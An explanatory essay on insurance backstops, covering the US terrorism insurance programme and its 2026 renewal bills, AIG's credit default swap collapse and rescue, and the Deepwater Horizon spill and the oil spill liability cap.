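The same rules can leave insurers without help. A company with $10 billion of premiums has a deductible of $2 billion, so it would pay all of a $2 billion loss from a truck bomb. A small insurer with $100 million of premiums has a deductible of only $20 million. But if an attack destroyed a single building and the small insurer owed $150 million for it, the industry's losses would be below the $200 million trigger and the insurer would get nothing.

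The government can recover its money through surcharges on policyholders. The amount it must recover depends partly on the industry's retention, which the Treasury recalculates each year as the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years. The retention was about $41 billion in 2020 and has grown since. The Treasury must collect 140% of the gap between the retention, or total insured losses if they are lower, and the losses insurers have paid themselves. It may recover or forgive the rest of what the government has paid, but these optional surcharges can't exceed 3% of premiums a year.

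The Act caps total insured losses at $100 billion a year. Above that, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything. The table assumes a retention of $50 billion and, for the two larger attacks, combined deductibles of $20 billion among the affected insurers. The first column shows the example above.

| | $5 billion loss | $60 billion loss | $150 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
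| Insurers pay | $1.32 billion | $28 billion | $36 billion |
| Government pays at first | $3.68 billion | $32 billion | $64 billion |
| Policyholders bear as unpaid claims | 0 | 0 | $50 billion |
| Compulsory surcharges | $5.15 billion | $30.8 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Government's result without optional surcharges | gain of $1.47 billion | cost of $1.2 billion | cost of $44.4 billion |

For the smallest attack, then, the Act works as a compulsory loan to the insurance industry, which businesses across the country repay with 40% added. A retention of $50 billion implies about $250 billion of yearly premiums in the covered lines, so the $5.15 billion surcharge would add about 2% to a year's premiums. For the largest attack, the federal bill is larger but the surcharges are smaller, because insurers' own payments use up most of the retention. The Treasury could choose to recover the other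 $44.4 billion, which would take about six years at 3% of premiums.

The Act provides the least protection against nuclear, chemical and biological attacks, which could do the most harm. Insurers must offer terrorism cover, but it can carry the same exclusions as their other cover, and American property policies exclude nuclear accidents and usually exclude chemical and biological contamination. If terrorists destroyed a city centre with a nuclear device, most property owners there could therefore have no claim for the government to share. Workers' compensation is the main exception. Pool Re, by contrast, covers contamination.

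### Certification

No attack has ever triggered the Act, and *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026), from Congressman Mike Flood's office, states that the programme has never had to pay a claim. The best-known test was the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, which killed three people. Insured property and liability losses were probably below $5 million, the legal minimum for certification. The Treasury never announced whether it would certify the bombing.

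To qualify, an attack must be violent or dangerous, cause damage in the United States (or to certain American aircraft, ships and missions abroad), and aim to coerce the public or the government. In 2007 Congress removed a requirement that the attack have a foreign connection. Attacks that are part of a war declared by Congress do not qualify, except for workers' compensation. Insurers later disputed which attacks count as war under their cyber policies.

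Certification matters to policyholders as well as to insurers. Many businesses that decline terrorism cover have policies that exclude only certified acts, so their ordinary property insurance may still pay for an attack unless the Treasury certifies it. That decision can come months after the attack and, unlike in Britain, nobody can appeal against it.

The House's 2026 renewal bill, H.R. 7128, is meant to speed up the decision on whether to certify an attack. The Treasury would have to announce a review within 30 days of starting it and decide within 90 days of the announcement. If it lacked information, it could extend the review until at most a year after the damage. If the deadline passed without a decision, the Treasury could no longer certify the attack. It would also have to give Congress a short explanation for each reviewed attack that it did not certify.

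These deadlines apply only once the Treasury chooses to begin a review, so a Secretary could avoid a decision by not beginning one. Cleaver raised a related worry in the House debate. He recalled reports that a federal employee had used political yard signs to decide who got disaster aid, and said "a capricious use" of the terrorism programme would undermine the certainty it was meant to provide. Nothing in the new text would let a court correct such a decision.

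### The lapse of January 2015

Congress wrote the Act as a temporary measure and has renewed it four times, in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. The 2015 renewal came late. In October 2014 Jimi Grande, a lobbyist for mutual insurers, told PropertyCasualty360 (2014) that he expected a renewal before Congress went home. The House passed a bill in December, but Senator Tom Coburn blocked it over an unrelated provision on licensing insurance agents. The Senate adjourned, and the Act expired on 31 December 2014. The new Congress passed a renewal within days of meeting, and President Obama signed it on 12 January 2015.

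*Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* (2026), from Senator Mike Crapo's office, describes what happened when the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act lapsed. Insurers had already filed exclusions with state regulators that would take effect if the Act ended, so terrorism cover disappeared from policies "immediately and without notice". The office was promoting a renewal bill, and its claim that cover became "effectively unavailable" nationwide is probably too strong. Some policies had no such exclusion, and insurers that sold terrorism cover separately, without federal support, continued to sell it.

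No wave of failed loans or abandoned building sites followed the 12-day lapse, but nearly everyone expected it to be short, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if the Act ended for good. It does show how insurers would protect themselves. They would not need to cancel policies or negotiate with customers, because the exclusions are already written. If an attack had come on 5 January 2015, some businesses would have learned only afterwards that they had no cover.

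### Is the backstop a subsidy?

Insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's promise. Suppose the insurer in the example has a 1 in 500 chance each year of its $5 billion loss. The government's expected payment is then about $7.4 million a year. A private reinsurer using the same multiple of the expected loss as Berkshire Hathaway did in California would charge about $46 million. Insurers' representatives call the programme free to taxpayers, and it nearly has been so far, but only because no one has made a claim.

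Congress's budget forecasters also treat the programme as inexpensive. They estimate, in figures printed in the Congressional Record, that H.R. 7128 would raise federal spending and revenue by several billion dollars each and reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion. The surcharge rules probably explain the reduction. The Treasury must collect surcharges from policyholders equal to 140% of part of the cost, and the bill sets deadlines for collecting them. For attacks from 2031 onwards the deadline is 30 September 2036, so the money arrives within the forecast period.

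So most of the subsidy in a moderate attack would come from other policyholders. The surcharge is the same percentage everywhere and applies even to businesses that never bought terrorism cover. A grain warehouse in Nebraska that pays $100,000 a year in premiums would owe about $2,100 after the $5 billion attack, although it faces almost none of the danger that a Manhattan office tower does. For attacks near the $100 billion ceiling, taxpayers would pay a larger share of the cost.

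### Crowding out

Free government cover can also displace private reinsurance, because reinsurers cannot compete with a price of zero. The lack of private reinsurance above insurers' deductibles is therefore poor evidence that the market could not supply any.

Congress has in effect run an experiment by making insurers bear more of the losses over time. The last row shows what the insurer with $2 billion of premiums would pay towards a $5 billion loss.

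| | 2003 | 2007 | Since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's deductible (share of premiums) | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Government's share above the deductible | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Industry loss that triggers payment | $5 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Insurer's share of the $5 billion loss | $0.63 billion | $1.09 billion | $1.32 billion |

The insurer's share has more than doubled, but cover has remained available. The broker Marsh found that 27% of its large American clients bought terrorism cover in 2003 and around 60% by the middle of the decade, and the proportion has stayed near that level. Lloyd's told Congress in June 2026 that the market had been stable and that many businesses still bought the cover. Private insurers could evidently bear more than Congress required of them in 2003, and they may be able to bear more than it requires now. In *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* (Hermann),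 an actuary notes that amendments to raise insurers' responsibility failed this time.

British experience supports the same conclusion. In 2015 Pool Re began buying private reinsurance for its fund, starting with £1.8 billion of cover and later increasing it to more than £2 billion. In 2019 it also sold investors a £75 million catastrophe bond, one of very few that have covered terrorism. These amounts are large compared with the losses from the IRA's bombs but small compared with a loss of $32.5 billion, so they are a better argument for raising the threshold for state support than for ending that support.

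The strongest argument for keeping a state layer may be that the government knows more than any reinsurer about current plots. Grande, the mutual insurers' lobbyist, who is still making the case for renewal, told Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, that insurers can't see data on attempted attacks because governments keep it secret, and that terrorists look for weak points and adapt to defences. Modellers can improve a hurricane model after every storm, but records of past attacks may mislead them if the attackers have read the same records. The government can also use its police and intelligence services to reduce the risk it is insuring.

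### Moral hazard

Terrorism insurance, like other insurance, could make a building's owner careless about security. But if one tower installs barriers and guards, attackers may choose the tower next door. *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* (Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani, 2005) argues that owners may therefore spend more on protecting themselves than is best for society, and that subsidised insurance can reduce the excess. This argument applies to barriers that only divert an attack, but not to precautions that limit the damage wherever the attack happens, such as shatterproof glass or a good evacuation plan.

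A government that guarantees terrorism losses has a financial reason to prevent attacks. After the Bishopsgate bomb, police put checkpoints on the roads into the City of London, where a third bomb would have cost Pool Re and possibly the Treasury hundreds of millions of pounds. But the bombings alone were reason enough for the checkpoints, so the guarantee deserves little credit for them.

The clearest incentive problem in the American Act is that an insurer's deductible depends on its total premiums and not on the location of the buildings it insures. Suppose two insurers each collect $2 billion in premiums. One has spread its policies across the country and could lose at most $500 million to a single attack, so the government would pay at most $80 million. The other has concentrated on Manhattan and could lose $5 billion, of which the government would pay $3.68 billion. The government charges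 neither insurer for this cover. Because insurers also bear 20% of losses above the deductible, the second could still lose $1.32 billion, which gives it some reason to limit its exposure. An ordinary reinsurer would also have charged it more than the first.

### Renewal in 2026

The Act expires on 31 December 2027. The House passed H.R. 7128 by 373 votes to 15 on 29 June 2026 (Carrier Management, 2026). The bill would extend the programme to the end of 2034, set new deadlines for certification and, for attacks from 2029, raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million. It would not change the $200 million trigger, the 20% deductible, the 80% federal share or the $100 billion ceiling.

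The U.S. Senate's shorter bill, S. 4395, the *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in April, only extends the programme to 2034 and updates the dates for surcharges. The Senate Banking Committee approved it by 24 votes to 0 on 17 September, according to Hemenway's *Senate Committee Sends TRIA Reauthorization to the Floor* (2026). The full Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 28 September.

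Neither bill is law yet, because the two chambers still have to agree on a single text. *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the bills "differ on key thresholds", but these differences are small compared with what the bills share. Lloyd's and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the House that they would prefer a renewal without changes but supported its bill. The certification deadlines matter more in practice than the new $10 million minimum, since an attack that costs between $5 million and $10 million would be far below the $200 million trigger anyway.

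The Senate bill's sponsors have also offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to the public power association APPA (2026). Insurers want a result by the end of 2026 because they are already negotiating policies that run past the expiry date, and some of those policies have to allow for a lapse. Bills that have not become law when the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced, according to The Indian Express' *US Congress lame-duck session explained* (2026). Congress would then have just under a year to pass a new bill before the exclusions could take effect.

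## 2008: AIG and the insurer that could not pay

Unlike the insurers that refused to cover reactors, vaccines and terrorism, American International Group (AIG) sold protection that it could not pay out on. AIG was the world's largest insurance organisation, with more than $1 trillion of assets. The protection, sold for very small fees, covered losses that would mostly come from one cause, a fall in American house prices. When prices fell, AIG could not raise the cash it owed, and the US government committed about $182 billion to keep it from collapsing.

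### Protection on the top layer

AIG sold this protection through credit default swaps. The buyer of a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to cover the loss if a bond or similar security misses a payment. If a $100 bond defaults and is then worth $40, the seller owes $60. Cassano (2010), the former head of AIG Financial Products, which sold the swaps, told the official inquiry into the crisis that the swaps provided "insurance-like protection". But the buyer of a swap doesn't have to own the bond, and the seller may have to hand over collateral when the bond's market price falls, long before any default.

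Among its swaps, AIG lost the most on those covering collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). To make a CDO, a bank pooled pieces of many mortgage securities, often the riskier pieces that were hard to sell, and issued new securities against the pool in layers called tranches. Losses wiped out the lowest tranche before they reached the next. The super-senior tranche was at the top, above tranches that already had the highest credit rating, AAA.

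In a $1 billion CDO whose super-senior tranche starts at 20%, investors in the lower tranches bear the first $200 million of losses. If AIG protected the super-senior tranche, it paid only for losses above that, so it had in effect sold an $800 million layer of insurance above a $200 million retention.

At the end of 2007 AIG's swaps covered $527 billion of assets, according to McDonald and Paulson's *AIG in Hindsight* (2015).

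| What the swaps covered | Amount |
|---|---|
| Corporate loans | $230 billion |
| Prime home mortgages | $149 billion |
| CDOs backed by mixed assets, largely mortgages | $78 billion |
| Corporate debt | $70 billion |

The buyers of the swaps on corporate loans and prime mortgages were mainly European banks, which wanted AIG's protection so that they could hold less capital. A bank with $1 billion of loans normally needed $80 million of capital. If it kept the first $80 million of losses and bought a swap on the other $920 million, it needed much less capital.

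The fees were small. In 2006 Financial Products had operating income of $949 million from all its businesses. Even if all of it had come from swaps, it would have been about 0.2% of the amount they covered. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to monitor the financial rescue, notes in its *June Oversight Report* (2010) that AIG recorded no capital charge when it sold a swap. The panel thinks this encouraged the company to sell too many swaps at too low a price.

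### Why the models showed almost no risk

Suppose a CDO holds 100 mortgage securities of equal size, each with a 5% chance of becoming worthless. The super-senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 of them fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 50 million. If the securities can only fail all together, in a nationwide fall in house prices, the chance is 1 in 20.

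*The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, explains that banks and rating agencies relied on diversification, expecting good loans in one region to offset bad ones in another. Instead, borrowers defaulted in large numbers wherever risky mortgages were common.

AIG's own model, designed by the finance professor Gary Gorton, also put the chance of loss near zero. If an insurer sets both its expected loss and its one-in-200-year loss at zero, the pricing formula used earlier gives a premium of zero, so almost any fee looks like profit. In August 2007 Cassano told investors that he could not imagine AIG "losing $1 in any of those transactions" in any reasonable scenario. AIG's chief executive said in December that the probability of a loss was "close to zero".

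The model forecast defaults, but not what would happen if the market price of the securities fell, customers demanded collateral, or AIG lost its high credit rating. The Oversight Panel also finds AIG's confidence odd, because the company's customers were paying for protection against the risk it dismissed.

Financial Products decided in December 2005 to stop writing swaps on CDOs with risky ("subprime") mortgages, because lending standards had slipped. But it took months to complete the deals already under way, including one that covered a CDO with 93% subprime assets, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011). AIG also kept the swaps it had already sold and barely hedged them. Some of the CDOs became riskier because their managers could replace old mortgages with new ones from 2006 and 2007, which were the most likely to default.

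AIG's cover for mortgage securities was cheap because it was priced with a model that was wrong about correlation. Anyone who applied Ulrich Beck's test in reverse, and took the low price as a sign of safety, would have wrongly concluded that losses on those securities were bounded and small. The cover also increased the danger, because it made CDOs look almost riskless to investors, whose money paid for more mortgage lending.

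### Collateral calls

The collateral AIG owed depended on the market price of the securities, their credit ratings and AIG's own rating. Goldman Sachs, for example, had swaps covering about $17 billion and could demand collateral only after a 4% fall in value, as long as AIG kept a rating in the AA range. A downgrade of AIG could therefore bring demands from many customers on the same day.

In July 2007 Goldman asked AIG for almost $2 billion in collateral. AIG disputed Goldman's pricing of the securities, which was easy to do because they seldom traded. Its position became harder to defend as the rating agencies downgraded the CDOs and as other companies, including Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, reported large losses on theirs. AIG wrote down its swaps by $11.5 billion for 2007, twice what Financial Products had earned since 1994.

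AIG was now in a spiral. Write-downs put pressure on its credit rating, downgrades raised its collateral bill, and paying the bill used up the cash that supported the rating. McDonald and Paulson give the amounts for the swaps on CDOs:

| Date in 2008 | Customers had demanded | AIG had paid | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 12 September | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
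| 15 September | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
| 16 September | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

On Friday 12 September, AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it would run out of cash within days. It had about $9 billion left. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008* explains that most of its easily sold assets belonged to its insurance subsidiaries, whose regulators restricted transfers to the parent company. Over the weekend AIG's board dismissed an offer from the investor Christopher Flowers and the German insurer Allianz, and talks with other investors failed.

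The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy early on Monday 15 September. That afternoon the three main rating agencies downgraded AIG by two or three notches, and its customers' total demands were $8.6 billion higher than on Friday. The New York Fed had asked JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs to organise a loan from a group of banks, but after Lehman's failure the banks chose to protect their own balance sheets instead.

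At this point AIG had not paid for any defaults on its CDO swaps. The first such loss, of $15 million, came in the last quarter of 2008.

### Losses in securities lending

AIG's life insurance subsidiaries did have to follow insurance rules, but they lost about $21 billion in 2008 by lending out their bonds. The lending programme was $88.4 billion at its peak. Banks that borrowed the bonds left cash as collateral and could ask for it back at short notice, so a company that lends bonds normally keeps most of the cash in safe investments that it can sell quickly. From late 2005 AIG increasingly used the cash to buy mortgage securities, and by the end of 2007 it had put 65% of it into securities that depended on house prices or consumer debts.

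When AIG's losses on swaps became known, the borrowers demanded about $24 billion back between 12 and 30 September, and withdrew $5.2 billion on 15 September alone. AIG could sell the mortgage securities only at a heavy loss, so the parent company had to find cash for two groups of creditors at once, which a lawyer who advised the New York Fed called a "double death spiral".

McDonald and Paulson examined the 11 AIG life insurers with more than $5 billion of assets that took part. Eight of them would have ended 2008 with negative regulatory capital without the about $19 billion of new capital that the rescue made possible.

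New York's insurance regulators maintain that the life insurers could have survived the lending losses if Financial Products had not existed. That may be right, but the Oversight Panel notes that the regulators' first version of this argument relied on the parent company having money to spare. The insurers' own rules kept the parent from taking their cash but did not stop the group from investing billions on their behalf in the same kind of asset that Financial Products was insuring.

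### What the rescue cost

On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion in return for almost 80% of the company. AIG soon needed more, so the U.S. Treasury bought preferred shares, and the New York Fed set up companies to buy the mortgage securities and the CDOs. The total commitment reached $182.3 billion, which the Treasury breaks down as nearly $70 billion of its own and $112 billion from the New York Fed.

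In June 2010 the Congressional Budget Office expected taxpayers to lose $36 billion on the AIG rescue. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Receives Payment From Its Final Sale of AIG Common Stock* reported in December 2012 that the government had instead recovered its whole commitment and made another $22.7 billion, of which $17.7 billion went to the Federal Reserve and $5.0 billion to the Treasury.

The profit was about 12% of the commitment, earned over four years on a company that private banks had refused to lend to, so it doesn't show that the rescue was a safe investment. The government had charged AIG nothing in advance for the guarantee because nobody had planned to give one.

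The swap customers did better than creditors usually do when a company fails. Maiden Lane III, a New York Fed company, bought the CDOs behind $62 billion of swaps for $26.8 billion, and the customers kept $35 billion of collateral. Together these gave them almost exactly the face value. The Oversight Panel criticised the government for not asking the customers to accept less. Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed in 2008, said that anything short of full payment would have caused a panic.

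### Insolvent or short of cash?

A company that owns more than it owes can still run short of cash if it can't sell its assets in time. A central bank can lend to such a company and expect repayment, but if the company owes more than it owns, it is insolvent and somebody has to bear a loss. Federal Reserve officials approved the loan after their staff told them that AIG had run short of cash and that its solvency was unclear.

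Cassano maintained that the swaps themselves were sound. Insurance Times' *Ex-AIG FP boss would have got taxpayer a better deal* quotes him as saying that there would have been "few, if any, realised losses" if the government had not unwound them. The Maiden Lane III assets returned 35% between late 2008 and their sale, mostly in 2012. Their 2008 prices were therefore probably too low, which gives his claim some support.

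McDonald and Paulson answer that the assets did lose money. The New York Fed made its 35% because it paid only 47 cents per dollar of face value and received about 64 cents from four years of interest and repayments, plus the final sale. By October 2014 the CDO securities had lost 12% of their original face value to write-downs, and 59% of them had suffered some loss. If the $62 billion that AIG had insured had also lost 12%, AIG would have owed about $7 billion. At a fee of 0.2% a year, it would have needed about 60 years to earn that much from those swaps.

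AIG as a whole lost $99.3 billion in 2008, slightly more than the $95.8 billion of capital it had at the start of the year. Some of that loss reflected panic prices that later recovered. An owner who could wait for years would probably have lost much less than AIG's capital, so Cassano was right that the market exaggerated the damage. But AIG had agreed to pay its customers according to market prices, and at those prices it had little or no capital left. McDonald and Paulson conclude that AIG was short of cash and that its solvency was in doubt, which seems the fairest reading.

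### How the failure could have spread

If AIG had gone bankrupt on 16 September, it would have owed six banks about $10 billion of the $11.4 billion shortfall. None would have lost more than 10% of its capital. But a bank that loses capital may sell assets to restore its ratio of borrowing to capital. McDonald and Paulson calculate that the six would have had to sell $312 billion to do so, about 30 times the original loss. Sales on that scale would have pushed prices down further and triggered more collateral demands elsewhere.

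AIG's failure would also have cancelled the swaps that let European banks hold less capital. McDonald and Paulson doubt that this would have mattered much, since regulators could have given the banks time to adjust. A bigger danger was that nobody outside AIG knew which companies were exposed to it. AIG had $20 billion of commercial paper outstanding, a type of short-term debt that money market funds bought in large amounts. Lehman had about $5.7 billion, and its failure set off a run on those funds. That run is good evidence that the government's fear of contagion was reasonable, though it does not show that every swap customer needed full payment.

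An ordinary insurer's bankruptcy usually has little to do with its policyholders' own losses. AIG would have gone bankrupt when its customers were already losing money on mortgages, because the fall in house prices that triggered their claims had also ruined its investments. Many of the banks it insured had taken on more risk because they thought AIG had covered it. The failure of such an insurer can spread losses further because its customers all lose their cover at once.

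### The regulatory gap and the reforms

A state insurance regulator would have required AIG to hold reserves against the swaps. But in 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which exempted most swaps from federal regulation and kept states from regulating them. New York's insurance department said the same year that a swap was not insurance if it paid out whether or not the buyer had suffered a loss.

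The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency for savings banks, supervised the whole group because AIG owned a small one. The agency reviewed the swaps in July 2007, a week before Goldman's first demand, and judged the risk too small to measure. Its former director told the Inquiry Commission that as late as September 2008 he had "no clue" how large AIG's liability on the swaps was.

The Commission blamed deregulation. Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG's Failure* (2011) reports the Commission's finding that insurance rules would have required adequate reserves and prohibited contracts that called for collateral. Peter Wallison, a Republican member who dissented, said the Commission had never found evidence that unregulated swaps contributed significantly to the crisis, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2011). He blamed government policies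 that promoted home ownership.

Wallison is persuasive about the housing bubble, which would have burst whatever AIG had done, but less persuasive about AIG, because its collateral calls came directly from the swaps. Still, reserves alone might not have saved it. MBIA and Ambac, two regulated bond insurers, also guaranteed CDOs and suffered some of the largest losses. Their regulators and managers had trusted much the same credit ratings. Ambac's parent company filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

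Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which barred states from regulating swaps as insurance, gave federal market regulators authority over them, and required many standard swaps to go through clearinghouses. A clearinghouse stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral from the first day, so a seller can't build up years of unpaid losses as AIG did. Its members also contribute to a fund, much like a mutual insurer's, that pays if one of them defaults. However, clearing concentrates risk in the clearinghouse. Unusual contracts such as AIG's CDO swaps are also hard to clear, so separate collateral rules cover many of those.

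The Act abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and let a new council of regulators place large insurers under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The council placed AIG under that supervision in 2013 and released it in 2017. Congress also restricted the emergency lending power that the Federal Reserve had used to lend AIG $85 billion on 16 September 2008. The Federal Reserve can now make emergency loans only through programmes open to a broad group of borrowers, so it could not make such a loan to a single insurer again unless Congress changed the law.

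## 2010: Deepwater Horizon and the cap on oil spill liability

On 20 April 2010, nineteen months after the AIG rescue, a well that the oil company BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig, and oil ran into the sea for 87 days. The resulting bill was far larger than BP's insurance, but unlike AIG, BP could pay. American law capped what BP owed for lost income, damaged property and harm to wildlife at $75 million, but BP waived the cap. By the end of 2017 the spill had cost it $65.8 billion before tax, according to BP (2018).

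### Liability under the Oil Pollution Act

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Under the Act, the company that holds the lease on an offshore well must pay for a spill even if it took all reasonable care, unless the cause was an act of God, an act of war or the conduct of certain third parties.

The leaseholder must pay the whole cost of containing and removing the oil. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)*, it must also pay damages, but only for the kinds of harm listed in the Act, which include harm to natural resources and property, lost profits and wages, and lost tax revenue. The U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters* sets the liability limit for an offshore facility at "the total of all removal costs plus $75,000,000". For an onshore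 facility, a single limit of $350 million covers both clean-up and damages.

A leaseholder loses the cap if it, or a contractor working for it, caused the spill through gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety or operating rule. It also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or help with the clean-up. Offshore drilling is subject to so many federal rules that it is hard to imagine a major blowout without a breach, so BP could never have counted on the cap.

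Operators must also prove in advance that they can pay. In federal waters the amount starts at $35 million and rises with the size of the worst spill the facility could cause, up to $150 million. An operator can show insurance, a bond or a guarantee from another company. A large operator can use its own balance sheet as proof, which the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, the federal agency that leases offshore areas, calls self-insurance. The amount has to cover clean-up as well as damages, so even $150 million could run out before any victim was paid.

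The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is the payer of last resort, financed mainly by a tax of a few cents on each barrel of oil. It pays for emergency work and for claims that the responsible company doesn't pay, then tries to recover the money. A company that has spent more than its legal limit can ask the Fund to reimburse the excess, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). In 2010 the Fund held about $1.6 billion and could spend at most $1 billion on one spill, including no more than $500 million for natural resources.

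### What BP paid

BP promised within weeks to pay all legitimate claims. In June 2010, after a meeting with President Obama, it agreed to put $20 billion into a trust for claimants over three and a half years. An independent administrator, the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, handled the early claims, and BP told American securities regulators that it had no role in his decisions. In October, BP told a federal court that it was waiving the cap. It also said it would not ask the Fund for repayment.

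BP's waiver of the cap probably made little difference to its legal liability, because in September 2014 Judge Carl Barbier found that BP had been grossly negligent, which would have removed the cap anyway. He assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to the rig's owner, Transocean, and 3% to Halliburton, which had cemented the well. But he ruled more than four years after the blowout, and without the waiver, shrimp fishermen might have had to wait that long to learn whether the cap applied.

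Gross negligence also raised the maximum fine under the Clean Water Act from $1,100 to $4,300 per barrel spilled. In January 2015 Barbier put the spill at 3.19 million barrels, well below the government's estimate. BP therefore faced a fine of at most $13.7 billion, several billion less than it had feared, according to Fortune's *BP catches a break as federal court cuts spill damage estimate* (2015). That July BP settled with the federal government, five states and hundreds of local governments for about $18.7 billion, to be paid over up to 18 years. The sum included a $5.5 billion fine.

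BP had already agreed to pay about $4 billion to settle federal criminal charges, and it had paid billions to businesses and residents. It recovered about $5 billion from its two partners in the lease, Anadarko and MOEX.

BP's estimate of the cost kept growing. In March 2011 it expected about $41 billion (Ramseur 2011, *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*), and the final figure was about 60% higher. As late as January 2018, BP took another charge because recently resolved claims had cost about seven times what it expected (Bousso, *BP Deepwater Horizon costs balloon to $65 billion*). An insurer that had covered BP without a policy limit would have faced the same unexpected increases, with less information than BP had.

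BP could absorb the cost because it was very profitable and sold assets. On its preferred measure, which excludes changes in the value of its oil inventories, it reported a loss of $4.9 billion in 2010 and a profit of $23.9 billion in 2011. In mid-2015 its shares were still worth about a third less than before the spill.

### How little of it was insured

BP bought very little insurance from outsiders. According to its 2018 report, its policy was generally to buy cover only where a law or contract required it. It insured some risks through a captive, an insurer it owned, so any payment would have been BP's own money. Press reports in 2010 put the captive's limit at $700 million per event, for damage to BP's property and lost production.

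Transocean carried about $750 million of liability cover. BP tried to claim on it because the drilling contract named BP as an additional insured party. In 2015 the Texas Supreme Court held that BP was covered only for liabilities that Transocean had taken on in the contract. Transocean had accepted responsibility for pollution that started on or above the surface, but this oil came from the seabed.

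The table sets these amounts beside BP's cost. The market figure is a rough one that brokers gave at the time.

| Source of money or limit in 2010 | Amount | Share of $65.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages | $75 million | 0.1% |
| Most that an operator had to prove it could pay | $150 million | 0.2% |
| Transocean's liability policies | $750 million | 1.1% |
| Fund's limit per spill | $1 billion | 1.5% |
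| Most liability cover one offshore operator could buy | about $1.5 billion | 2.3% |

The comparison with the cap is a little unfair, because the cap never applied to fines, criminal penalties or the clean-up, which alone cost about $14 billion. Excluding all three leaves about $40 billion, mostly damages and legal costs, which is still more than 500 times the cap.

BP's lack of insurance is poor evidence that insurers had refused to cover it, because a company that earns more than $20 billion in a good year can pay for an ordinary accident itself and save the insurer's margin. The market's limit of about $1.5 billion is better evidence of insurers' capacity, but demand was also weak. Small operators had no legal reason to buy more than $150 million of cover, and the largest preferred to insure themselves.

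### The same spill by a small operator

Suppose the leaseholder had been a small company with no partners and no assets beyond the $150 million it had proven it could pay. Assume the clean-up costs $14 billion and damages come to $30 billion, which are round numbers close to BP's. Fines don't matter, because a bankrupt company wouldn't pay them. Assume also that the clean-up uses up the available money first, since it starts at once and claims take months.

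| Payer under the 2010 rules | Clean-up | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and its insurers | $0.15 billion | 0 |
| Trust Fund | $1 billion | 0 |
| No committed payer | $12.85 billion | $30 billion |

The committed payers would cover less than 3% of the total. The Coast Guard would surely continue the clean-up, but Congress would have to approve the money, so taxpayers would pay for most of it. Even if the Fund set aside its permitted $500 million for natural resources, it would cover less than 2% of the damages.

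Fishermen, hotel owners and the states could still sue the rig's owner and the other contractors. In the real case, Transocean and Halliburton eventually paid about $2.7 billion, around half of it in penalties. Transocean had first asked a court to limit its liability under an 1851 shipping law to about $27 million, the value of what remained of its rig. If the whole $2.7 billion had gone to the victims, they would have received 9 cents on the dollar. Any further payment would have depended on a bailout.

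Removing the $75 million cap would not change any figure in the table, because the operator would go bankrupt after spending 1% of what the clean-up required and would have no money left for damages. The cap reduces what victims receive only if the company can afford the clean-up and has not lost the cap's protection through carelessness.

### Would higher liability drive out small firms?

In May 2010 Senator Robert Menendez of New Jersey proposed raising the cap to $10 billion, but Republican senators blocked the bill. In July the House voted 209 to 193 to abolish the cap, but the Senate never passed the measure. Opponents argued that smaller companies could not find insurance for such sums. Senator James Inhofe, who helped block the Menendez bill, said it would leave the Gulf to the biggest oil companies and to foreign state-owned ones.

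Obama's national commission on the spill called the $75 million cap insufficient in January 2011. It asked Congress to raise both the cap and the amount operators must prove they can pay, so that victims would be paid even if the company went bankrupt, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf oil spill report warning*. The commission gave no figure. Sharpless (2011), who ran the conservation group Oceana, criticised it in *What the Oil Spill Commission Missed* for not recommending abolition of the cap. Doroshow (2011), in *Statement On BP Commission Report*, wanted Congress to abolish the Fund's limit per spill as well, arguing that companies spend enough on safety only if they face the full cost of an accident. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, preferred private assessment of the risk at each well.

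Inhofe's objection has some force, but pooling would greatly weaken it. Suppose a small operator has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a spill that costs $10 billion. If an insurer covers only that operator and holds the full $10 billion against the risk, the pricing formula used earlier gives a premium of about $918 million a year, which no small company could pay. If 50 such operators join a pool and their accidents are independent, the one-in-200-year loss is a single spill, so the pool still needs to hold only $10 billion. Each operator's premium falls to about $27 million a year.

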